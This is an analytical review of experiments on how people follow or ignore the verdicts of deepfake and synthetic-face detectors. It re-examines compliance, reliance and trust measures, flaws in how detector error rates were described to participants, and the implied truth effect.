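Chancey, Bliss, Yamani and Handley, whose participants flew a simulated aircraft, proposed that an alarm's errors change people's behaviour by changing their trust in it, at least when something is at risk. Zhou and colleagues tested this with synthetic faces. In July and August 2024 they recruited 400 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the answers of 390.

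Each participant judged 32 faces with the help of one detector and 32 with the help of another. Neither detector was real, but the researchers described one as having an FPR of 30% and the other as having an FPR of 3%, and varied which came first. They assigned the labels so that half of each detector's flags and half of its clearances were wrong. Since the two detectors performed identically, any consistent difference in how people used them has to come from the descriptions.

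About half of the participants first read a warning about deepfakes. It contained one story about criminals who fake pictures of a kidnapped tourist and another about a mother accused of faking videos of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. Participants rated their trust after each set of faces and, at the end, how serious it would be to confuse real images with deepfakes.

### How people used two worthless detectors

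The first two columns of results show the means that Zhou and colleagues report. The other two can be calculated from those means if the scores are the agreement version, which they probably are.

| Group | Described FPR | Compliance | Reliance | Faces called synthetic | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 39.5% | 27 points |
| No warning | 3% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 46% | 26 points |
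| Warning | 30% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45.5% | 35 points |
| Warning | 3% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 43.5% | 27 points |

The last column is the share of flagged faces that participants called synthetic minus the share of cleared faces they called synthetic. This equals compliance + reliance − 1 and would be zero if participants had ignored the labels.

Participants who had not read the warning complied less with the detector described as having the higher FPR (p = .001) and relied on it more (p = .0001). Those who had read the warning complied more with the high-FPR detector (p = .0015), and their reliance on the two detectors did not differ significantly.

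Although the labels carried no information, they influenced people a good deal in every condition. Zhou and colleagues don't mention giving feedback, and without it, participants who could only guess which faces were synthetic had no way to learn that the labels were uninformative.

### Thirty of a hundred real photos, or thirty of a hundred flagged ones

An FPR of 30% means that the detector flags 30 of every 100 real photos. Zhou and colleagues gave participants the term and this definition, but their worked example described 1 − PPV instead: "among 100 photos identified as fake, ONLY 30 of them are actually real". Participants were therefore in effect told that one detector's flags were right 70% of the time and the other's 97%, when the true figure for both was 50%.

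The confusion may not matter much when half of the images are synthetic. But when only 5% are, the earlier example detectors with these two FPRs are wrong on 86 and 39 of every 100 images they flag. Someone who learned what an FPR means from these instructions would trust flags far too much on a website where fakes are rare.

Both descriptions also included the statement that the detector "rarely misclassifies real images as fake in the mistakes they do make". Taken literally, this means that most of its mistakes are missed fakes. A detector with 30 false alarms among 100 flags would then have to miss many more than 30 fakes, so its failure to flag an image would be poor evidence that the image is real. The descriptions differed in tone as well as in the percentage given. The 30% version included the word "ONLY" and a sentence cautioning that the AI will make mistakes, and the other version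 had neither.

Participants followed both detectors' flags too little, judging by what they had read about the detectors. By that description, the flags were right 70% or 97% of the time, depending on the detector, and someone who cannot tell the faces apart and thinks both kinds of error equally bad should follow every flag from either one. With the verdicts participants actually received, however, a guesser would have been equally accurate at any level of compliance.

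People who were told that a system's flags were nearly faultless believed fewer than 60% of them. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that people who distrust a detection system tend to ignore its deepfake warnings even when the system performs well, but the experiment could not show this because neither of its systems performed well.

### Why "real" seemed more believable than "synthetic"

Reliance was higher than compliance in all four conditions, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.58. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to distrust of the detectors, but distrust alone should lower belief in both labels. They also point to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings seem more credible.

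Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, derived the effect from Bayes's theorem before testing it with news headlines. A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose fact-checkers examine a share c of all headlines, misjudge a share e of those, and tag the ones they consider false. A true headline stays untagged with probability 1 − c × e, and a false one with probability 1 − c × (1 − e). Seeing no tag should therefore multiply a reader's odds that the headline is true by

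(1 − c × e) ÷ [1 − c × (1 − e)]

If the checkers examine half of the headlines and misjudge a tenth of those, this ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7. So it is reasonable to believe untagged headlines somewhat more, as long as the checkers are right more often than wrong. If they also tag the headlines they find to be true, an untagged headline is one that nobody has checked. True and false headlines are then equally likely to be untagged, and the effect should disappear.

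In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated headlines, and some of them saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. The perceived accuracy of untagged headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were small, about a third the size of the drop for tagged headlines.

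The second experiment used a much more conspicuous "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. They would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines were stamped, but 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines when most other false headlines were stamped. This happened even though Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that unchecked headlines would carry no stamp. When most true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, the effect disappeared, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines.

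Every face in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues came with a verdict, so it resembled the condition in which the implied truth effect disappeared. Participants who believed that a cleared face was real were accepting an explicit label, not drawing a conclusion from a missing warning. The effect is more plausible on platforms that label only AI-generated images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with images. Labels on the AI-generated images made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made ones. Those human-made images were correctly left unlabeled, but the absence of a label did not indicate whether the claims were true.

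A simpler explanation for the high reliance is that people call most faces real with or without a detector. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers without a tool correctly identified 62% of the real images but 20% of the synthetic ones. Someone who judged an equal mix of real and synthetic images this way, ignoring the detector's labels, would score 0.71 for reliance and 0.29 for compliance.

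Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to judge any faces unaided, so we don't know how often they would have called faces real without a label. If the figure was 56%, both labels had the same influence, because adding 14 points in each direction gives the observed averages. In a study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, students called about 68% of faces real, and the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, which Nightingale and Farid had also used. If Zhou's participants had been as likely to answer "real" without a label, the flags would have raised agreement by 26 points and the clearances by only 3. The "synthetic" label would then have been much more persuasive than the "real" label, which is the opposite of what the raw scores suggest. The students were different people doing a somewhat different task, so their answers cannot establish the baseline for this experiment, but the comparison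 between the two labels depends on that baseline.

### Relying more on the detector with more false alarms

Without the warning, people relied on the high-FPR detector 7 points more than on the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants may have inferred that such a detector would be less likely to label a synthetic image as real. Yet they also discuss the high reliance under the heading of "misperceptions" about the AI's performance. A mistaken belief would call for a different remedy than a sensible inference would.

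The inference is sound if the two detectors are equally good and differ only in their threshold. Users should then comply less with the detector that flags images more readily and rely on it more, as the group without the warning did. The nearly equal effects of the two detectors' labels (27 and 26 points) are also consistent with this, because changing the threshold makes one verdict better evidence and the other worse by similar amounts.

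However, nothing in the descriptions indicated that the detectors were equally good, and the numbers pointed the other way. Suppose a participant took both statements about the first detector at face value, that it flags 30% of real photos and that 30% of the photos it flags are real. With an even mix, both can be true only if it catches 70% of the fakes:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70

The same calculation gives the second detector a hit rate of 97%. The two detectors' NPVs would then be 0.70 and 0.97. A user who had worked this out would rely more on the low-FPR detector, but it is unlikely that any participant did the calculation. The inference Zhou and colleagues propose is a reasonable guess about alarms in general, but these participants had no good reason to apply it here.

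Participants may not have made any inference about clearances. After reading that 30 of 100 flagged photos are real, they may have become less willing to call any face synthetic. They called 39.5% of the faces synthetic with the high-FPR detector and 46% with the other. A general shift like this lowers compliance and raises reliance, whatever people believe about missed fakes. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required asking participants how many fakes they expected each detector to miss. The extra reliance is therefore not clear evidence of a misperception, and it is only weak evidence of good reasoning.

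### The warning and the trust ratings

The warning mainly raised compliance with the high-FPR detector, from 0.53 to 0.63. The other three scores moved by 0.03 or less. Zhou and colleagues explain that people who see a high risk prefer false alarms to missed fakes, and so side with the detector that gives more false alarms.

That preference would be a reason to choose a cautious detector, but it doesn't make the detector's flags more believable. A user who comes to fear missed fakes should follow flags from both detectors more readily and clearances from both less readily, but with the low-FPR detector, compliance fell slightly and reliance rose slightly. She should also follow flags that are right 97% of the time at least as readily as flags that are right 70% of the time, however much she fears missed fakes. People who had read the warning followed the less accurate flags more readily,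 so a sensible response to the stated accuracy cannot explain their behaviour.

The warning also probably did not make anyone more afraid. On a seven-point scale, people who had read it rated the risk 4.78 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who had not, and the difference was not significant. Participants gave these ratings after seeing 64 faces, so an early effect could have worn off. The text was an odd choice, because it went on to say that the accusation against the mother had collapsed and that experts thought the cheerleading videos were authentic. One of its two stories was therefore about people mistaking genuine footage for a deepfake, which could have made readers more worried about false alarms.

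Because the warning was randomly assigned, it probably changed people's behaviour. The results do not show that perceived risk caused the change, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two groups as having high and low perceived risk.

Average trust was 3.62 out of 7 for the high-FPR detector and 3.75 for the low-FPR one, a statistically significant but tiny difference (0.09 standard deviations). Both averages are below the neutral point of 4, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that participants distrusted both detectors. The three items in their trust scale hardly support that conclusion, because someone could trust a detector completely and still disagree with all of them. One is about whether participants "must trust" the AI system if most other users do, and the other two also concern what other people think or use.

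The researchers then tested whether trust explained the effect of the described FPR on behaviour and found that it didn't. For reliance, only the direct effect of the FPR was significant. Compliance averaged 0.58 over both groups with either detector, so there was little effect to explain.

The test also has a statistical fault. Its degrees of freedom (4 and 775) imply 780 records, two for each of the 390 participants, so the model appears to have treated each person as two unrelated people. This makes differences within a person harder to detect. The trust difference between the detectors was significant in a within-participant comparison, but its p-value in the model was .196, about what one would get by comparing separate groups of 390. For the link between trust and behaviour, the fault instead makes results look more certain than they are, and there was still no significant link. That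 part of the null result is therefore fairly safe for this questionnaire, but it does not rule out an effect of trust in the detector itself.

Three findings hold despite these objections: people followed labels that carried no information, the description of a detector changed how they used identical verdicts, and a text about deepfakes changed how they responded to the description. The third most needs to be replicated, because neither the stated accuracy nor the measured fear of deepfakes explains it. The analysis also averages each person's answers over a small set of faces, so the pattern might differ with other faces. In their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues replaced this kind of analysis with one that allowed for differences between headlines, though their results stayed much the same.

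### What to tell people about a detector's errors

Much of the uncertainty comes from how Zhou and colleagues described the detectors, and an earlier experiment tested which descriptions people can use. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 students steer with a joystick while a threat detector monitored photographs from drones, much as in Yang's later experiment with Schuler. The detector announced "Danger" when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Students could open the photographs to check, but had to stop steering to do so. Threats appeared on 30% of trials.

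Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker detector (d′ 1.5) and 50 with a better one (d′ 3). One group learned each detector's overall accuracy, another learned its two predictive values, and the third learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate (1 − FPR). Compliance and reliance count only the verdicts that students followed without opening the photographs.

| Detector | What students learned | Compliance | Reliance |
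|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | right 74% of the time | 32% | 47% |
| Weaker | PPV 54%, NPV 92% | 18% | 84% |
| Weaker | hit rate 87%, correct rejection rate 69% | 33% | 38% |
| Better | right 90% of the time | 58% | 80% |
| Better | PPV 78%, NPV 97% | 48% | 91% |
| Better | hit rate 93%, correct rejection rate 89% | 55% | 60% |

The kind of information did not significantly affect compliance, but it had a large effect on reliance. With the weaker detector, students who knew the predictive values accepted 84% of the silences unchecked, while those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates accepted 38%. The second group spent more time checking but was no better at detecting threats. It also steered worse and earned the lowest total scores.

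Du and colleagues expected this because a hit rate is useful only after a calculation that most people find hard. They give the example of an airport scanner that catches 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are right. People may easily mistake the 95% for the chance that an alarm is right, because both figures seem to describe how well the scanner identifies threats.

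Judging by their reliance, many of the students seem to have made the same mistake about silences. Across the six conditions, the figure they could most easily have taken for the accuracy of a silence was 69%, 74%, 89%, 90%, 92% or 97%, and reliance rose in the same order, from 38% to 91%. But two of the three lowest figures come from the weaker detector, so part of the rise reflects how good the detectors were.

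Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of following, a strategy called probability matching. By this standard, a student should check 8 of 100 silences when the NPV is 92%. But a student who cannot tell which silences are wrong should accept them all if the burden of checking is about equal to the possible benefit. By either standard, the students who knew the predictive values came closest to the ideal.

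Zhou and colleagues' example explained flags in the right form, by telling people how many of 100 flagged photos were real, but they called this figure an FPR and gave no equivalent for clearances. Participants had to guess how far to believe the "real" label, so their reliance is hard to judge. A better description would state how many of 100 flagged images are synthetic and how many of 100 cleared images are real, and the labels would have to match those figures.

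This advice is harder to follow outside a laboratory. The students practised the calculation until they got it right, saw the figures throughout and learned after every trial whether they had been correct. The base rate was also fixed. People use a public image detector on very different mixes of real and synthetic pictures, so whoever publishes its predictive values has to choose a base rate, and the figures will mislead users whose own mix is far from it.

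## What other experiments with synthetic media show

Zhou and colleagues used labels that carried no information and never asked participants to judge a face unaided. In several other experiments, the verdicts were mostly or always right, and the researchers recorded participants' unaided answers. The researchers rarely report compliance and reliance separately, but some publish totals that let readers estimate both.

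### Why people agree more often with "real"

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, had 1,560 people judge faces online. Each person judged 18 faces alone and then 18 others with an AI's help. Every set contained 6 photographs and 12 synthetic faces, two from each of six image generators. The newest generator was StyleGAN3, from 2021. The two detectors that the researchers trained were right about only 50% and 60% of the faces. These figures are too old to show what detectors can do now, but the way people responded to the labels may have dated less.

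Participants agreed with both detectors more often when the label was "authentic" than when it was "synthetic". Boyd and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to judge images real. Working alone, people correctly accepted 66% of the photographs but identified only 52% of the synthetic faces. They identified at least 90% of the faces from two of the generators but only about a quarter of those from StyleGAN2 and a variant of it. They judged the faces in this second group real more often than they did actual photographs. A "synthetic" label therefore contradicted what people already believed more often than an "authentic" label did.

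As in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, such a lean can produce a gap between how often people's answers match the detector's flags and how often they match its clearances, even if nobody reads the labels. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of the photographs and 90% of the synthetic faces. In a set of 18 faces, it would on average flag 11.4 as synthetic and clear 6.6. Someone who ignored the detector and answered as people did without its help would match 51% of the flags and just over 62% of the clearances.

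Boyd and colleagues also tested an invented AI with 90% accuracy, by assigning the labels themselves. They report only overall agreement for it, but that is enough for a rough estimate of both measures. If f is the share of faces that the AI flagged, then in the agreement version

agreement = f × compliance + (1 − f) × reliance

share called synthetic = f × compliance + (1 − f) × (1 − reliance)

Participants agreed with 62.8% of this AI's labels, and their accuracy on the two kinds of face implies that they called 47.8% of all faces synthetic. If the AI was equally accurate on photographs and synthetic faces, it labelled 63% of faces synthetic (f = 0.63), and compliance is about 0.58 and reliance about 0.70. Both are only 7 or 8 points above what people who ignored the labels would score, so the two labels had about the same influence. Other assumptions about the AI's errors barely change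 the estimate of compliance, but reliance could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.82.

On the same assumption, the AI's PPV was 0.95 and its NPV 0.82. A participant who followed every label would have been right 90% of the time, but the average participant was right only 63% of the time. Participants' accuracy and their agreement with the AI together imply that they followed about 64% of the correct labels and 48% of the wrong ones. They lost far more accuracy by rejecting correct labels than by accepting wrong ones, so by the standard of policy they badly under-trusted this AI. Their under-trust was partly excusable, because nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, and Boyd and colleagues don't mention giving feedback.

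### Whether people notice how good a detector is

Boyd and colleagues conclude that people recognise an AI's quality just by watching its decisions. They compared groups that saw AIs of different accuracy without being told how accurate the AIs were. The last column below gives the agreement expected if people ignored the AI's labels. It assumes that they would be right 56.5% of the time, as unaided participants were, and that their errors would be independent of the AI's.

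| AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if they had ignored the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 48% | 45% |
| 50% | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 51% |
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 55% |

Agreement was 15 points higher with the best AI than with the worst, but about 10 of those points would have appeared even if nobody had looked at the labels. The labels seem to have added about 8 points with the best AI and 3 with the worst. This difference is some evidence that people discounted the worst AI, though each of these two groups had only 50 people. There is no clear sign that people could tell a 90% accurate AI from a 50% accurate one. However, the 50% and 60% AIs were real detectors and may have failed on the same faces as people did, which would raise agreement even if the labels had no influence.

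Participants could plausibly have used the easy fakes to spot a very bad AI without feedback. Four of the 18 faces came from the two generators that fooled almost nobody, and an AI that is wrong 90% of the time would call most of those four "authentic". Participants could see that these labels were obviously wrong, but they could not have seen the rarer errors of a better AI on faces that fooled them too. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes a similar process. It used computational modelling of a deepfake detection task and found that people's willingness to agree with an AI shifted with their trust in it, which depended on what they expected it to be able to do.

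Participants who saw the AI that was 10% accurate did about as well as people working alone. They could have scored 90% by reversing its labels, which were as informative as those of an AI that was 90% accurate.

Participants who were correctly told that the AI was 90% accurate classified 65% of faces correctly, compared with 63% for those who were not told. Boyd and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowing the AI's accuracy, but with 50 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference. Informed participants were more accurate on synthetic faces (65% compared with 58%) but less accurate on photographs (66% compared with 73%). The same calculation as before puts their compliance at about 0.66 instead of 0.58, and their reliance at 0.65 instead of 0.70. If the shift is real, the statement about accuracy made participants more likely to accept the AI's flags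 but not its clearances. Even these participants rejected about a third of the AI's correct labels, which is harder to excuse when they knew it was right 90% of the time than when they had no accuracy figure.

Agreement differed in the expected direction when researchers misstated the AI's accuracy. When they described the 60% AI as 90% accurate, agreement was 60% instead of 56%. When they described the 90% AI as 60% accurate, agreement was 62% instead of 65%. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

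In the main experiment, some participants saw a heat map of the parts of the face that had mattered most to the detector. Participants who saw only a label averaged 59% accuracy with the conventionally trained detector and 61% with the better one. With a heat map added, accuracy was about 56%, no better than with no help, although participants generally agreed with the detector more often. The map seems to have caused a form of over-trust, in which people followed weak detectors more without getting better at choosing when to do so.

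### Changing an answer after seeing the verdict

In a 2022 experiment with deepfake videos, Groh and colleagues asked people for a first answer before showing them a model's prediction. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva report in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024) that people who saw the prediction adjusted their answer 24% of the time and changed their mind only 12% of the time. Josephs and colleagues call this a surprisingly low willingness to use the AI.

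However, the 12% is a share of all answers, including those that already matched the model's prediction. If people and the model disagreed on a third of the videos, people would have switched in 36% of disagreements. The figure also pools "real" and "fake" predictions, so it measures neither compliance nor reliance.

The rate of switching doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones either. However, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2026) reports that Groh's participants were more accurate with the model's prediction than people without it, and more accurate than the model alone. The improvement over unaided people suggests that participants switched to right answers more often than to wrong ones. If the advantage over the model holds for individuals as well as for averaged answers, people who ended up disagreeing with the model were right more often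 than it was. That would mean participants used an imperfect tool well, despite the low rate of switching.

Josephs and colleagues used the same design in an experiment with 298 people, but with a model that was always right. Participants rated a video on a scale from certainly real to certainly fake, saw the model's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some read the verdict as text, while others saw the video again, with the face rippling and warping if it was fake and unchanged if it was real.

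When every flag is right, the literal, agreement and correct-verdict versions of compliance all equal the participants' final accuracy on the fakes. The distorted videos produced higher compliance than text for fakes that were moderately or very hard to detect, and the same compliance for easy ones. People revised their ratings more often with the distorted videos, but the revisions were no larger. Josephs and colleagues analysed only the fake videos, so their comparison does not measure reliance.

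Participants could not over-trust a perfect model, and any who held out against it were under-trusting it. Willingness to revise an answer had no correlation with unaided accuracy once the researchers allowed for confidence, but it was lower among people who had been more confident at the start (a partial correlation of −0.39). It is unclear whether distortion is also a better way to deliver an imperfect detector's verdicts. If it makes flags more persuasive in general, it may also make false alarms more persuasive, by making a genuine face look wrong.

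A study at the University of Amsterdam has the same limitation. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 people in the United Kingdom ten images each, half of them AI-generated. The images had circulated as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Each image disappeared after ten seconds. Participants judged whether it was AI-generated, rated their confidence, saw a commercial detector's verdict and chose whether to change their answer. The researchers warned participants that such tools are not always accurate, but had picked this detector because it was right about every image in the study.

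Participants changed 41% of their answers about realistic-looking images and 34% about less realistic ones. Farooq and de Vreese infer that people turn to the tool more when an image looks realistic. But participants' first answers were also wrong more often for realistic AI-generated images (46%, against 33% for less realistic ones), so their answers conflicted with the detector's results more often. We would therefore expect them to change more answers about realistic images even if they were equally willing to follow the detector for both kinds. The finding that unsure participants changed more answers has the same weakness, because people who are unsure are probably wrong more often.

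The rates suggest that participants followed the detector in most disagreements. If they misjudged genuine images as often as AI-generated ones, the detector contradicted about 40% of their answers, and they changed almost that many. If they misjudged as many as 60% of the genuine images, they still switched in about three quarters of disagreements, assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the detector had just confirmed. Josephs and colleagues describe much more reluctance. Participants may have switched more readily here partly because the image had disappeared and they could not look at it again before deciding. The detector was never wrong, so the study cannot show whether they would have followed incorrect advice as readily.

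*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* also tested the effect of asking for a first answer. Some people saw the AI's advice along with the item, and others saw it only after a first evaluation. The advice improved detection, and its timing made no difference to performance. This is reassuring for experiments that collect first answers, although compliance and reliance could still differ when accuracy is equal. The result may not extend to other tasks. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which physicians did best when AI advice came after their own diagnosis.

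### Rare fakes, short clips and divided attention

In most of these experiments, people see many fakes and have plenty of time. In a separate study, Josephs and colleagues changed one condition at a time, with 180 people in each. Participants judged short videos of faces from a 2019 collection and learned after each answer whether they had been right. One set of groups saw ordinary deepfakes, and another saw deepfakes with the rippling distortion.

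| Viewing condition | Fakes caught, no alert | Fakes caught, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Half the videos fake, no time limit | 73% | 95% |
| Only 20% fake | 55% | 95% |
| Two-second clips | 65% | 94% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67% | 93% |
| Degraded video | 66% | 93% |

Short clips, a second task and poor video all reduced people's sensitivity. When fakes were rare, people instead raised their cutoff for calling a video fake. Josephs and colleagues count the resulting drop in detection as greater susceptibility, but some of it is good judgement. If only one video in five is fake and both kinds of error are equally bad, a viewer with the sensitivity they measured should raise the cutoff from 0 to about 1.1. Participants caught 55% of the fakes, which implies that they raised theirs to only about 0.5, so by that standard they were still too ready to call a video fake.

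With the distorted videos, detection stayed above 90% in every condition. This result measures how visible the alert was, and measures compliance only loosely, because participants saw the distorted face in place of the original and had no separate verdict to accept or reject. It also depended on a detector whose flags were right however rare the fakes became. An ordinary detector's PPV falls as fakes become rarer, so if its alerts were as compelling as these, viewers would wrongly reject many genuine videos.

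### ChatGPT, peers and experts as advisers

Few experiments with detectors compare them with other sources of advice, so most cannot show whether people treat a machine's verdict differently from a person's. Fu and Hanaki made this comparison with text. Students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. Some were written by people, some were generated by GPT-2, and some combined the two in varying proportions. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, then saw someone else's estimate and could revise their own. They earned more money for more accurate estimates and learned their results only at the end.

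In sessions in 2023 and 2024, students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and fellow students' estimates 0.33, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The two sources were almost equally accurate. ChatGPT scored 0.721 and the students 0.719, on a scale where answering 50% every time would score 0.603.

How much weight was justified? If an adviser's errors are as large as one's own, measured by their average square, then equal weighting minimises the expected squared error:

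expected squared error = w²M + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)K

Here w is the weight of advice, M is the average squared error of each source and K is the average product of their errors. The average squared error of the combined estimate is lowest at w = 0.5 whenever K is smaller than M. A fellow student's estimate is on average as good as one's own, so the weight of 0.33 that students gave to peers was too low. ChatGPT was slightly more accurate than the students' first answers, so the weight of 0.59 they gave to it was at most a little too high. Most of the gap between the two weights therefore comes from students trusting their peers too little, rather than trusting ChatGPT too much.

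In further sessions in 2025, participants gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.51 and those of linguistic experts 0.55. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI detection had changed in the meantime. The experts' estimates scored only 0.692. The researchers decline to compare this score with those of the other sources because the experts, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy. But these were the estimates that students received, and they gave them more weight than ChatGPT's better ones. Participants seem to have relied more on reputation than on accuracy, which they could not check.

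Compliance and reliance can't be calculated from these results, because the advice was a number and the published weights combine advice that an article was mostly human-written with advice that it was mostly generated. The generated text also came from a model that was already old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about detecting the output of current models.

### When a person and a detector disagree

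Postiglione and colleagues didn't show participants a detector's verdict, so their study doesn't measure compliance or reliance. It does bear on what a user should do when she and a detector disagree. People typically err by accepting fakes, while detectors typically err by flagging genuine videos. Both errors lead to the same disagreement, in which the detector flags a video that looks real to the user. Knowing these tendencies therefore doesn't tell her whether she or the detector is wrong.

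Confidence was a better sign of accuracy for people than for detectors. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, people's confidence in the benchmark videos averaged 0.87 when they were right and 0.74 when they were wrong. The detectors' confidence averaged 0.85 and 0.81, and the difference almost disappeared on the home recordings. A user choosing which flags to override would therefore learn more from her own confidence than from the detector's. This holds for comparisons between videos, but it doesn't mean that confident people are better judges, since participants' belief in their own ability before the task did not predict their accuracy.

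Postiglione and colleagues also report that human and machine errors were statistically independent, which would support the assumption behind the ideal cutoffs, but their evidence is weak. They found no videos on which the averaged human judgement and the averaged machine judgement were both confidently wrong. On the benchmark, however, the human average was confidently wrong on only 19 of about 1,000 videos, and the machine average on one. With so few failures, an overlap would be unlikely even if the errors had a moderate tendency to coincide.

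The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public. Journalists, fact-checkers and moderators may behave differently because they use the same tool repeatedly, can look for an image's source, and are held responsible for their mistakes. They may also hear about false alarms more often. Farooq and de Vreese mention journalists and photographers who complained that Meta's labels marked genuine pictures as "Made with AI". These complaints show that professionals notice wrong flags. To show whether they also stop believing correct flags, an experiment would have to record their decisions after the tool flags an image and after it clears one.

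The designs differ in ways that decide what each can reveal about trust:

| Study | Verdict shown | PPV and NPV | Unaided baseline | Feedback | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues, invented AIs | "synthetic" or "authentic" | about 0.95 and 0.82 (90% AI); 0.18 and 0.05 (10% AI) | 18 other faces | none mentioned | rough compliance and reliance; under-trust of the 90% AI |
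| Josephs and colleagues, viewing conditions | distorted face if fake | 1 and 1 | separate groups | after every answer | how visible the alert is |
| Josephs and colleagues, revised answers | text or distorted face | 1 and 1 | first answer | none | compliance; under-trust only |
| Farooq and de Vreese | likelihood that the image is AI-generated | 1 and 1 | first answer | none during the task | how often people changed answers, both verdicts pooled; under-trust only |
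| Fu and Hanaki | estimated percentage of human writing | not defined for a numerical estimate | first answer | only at the end | weight of advice; too little weight on peers |
| Postiglione and colleagues | none | not applicable | every answer | not applicable | where human and machine errors differ; nothing about trust |
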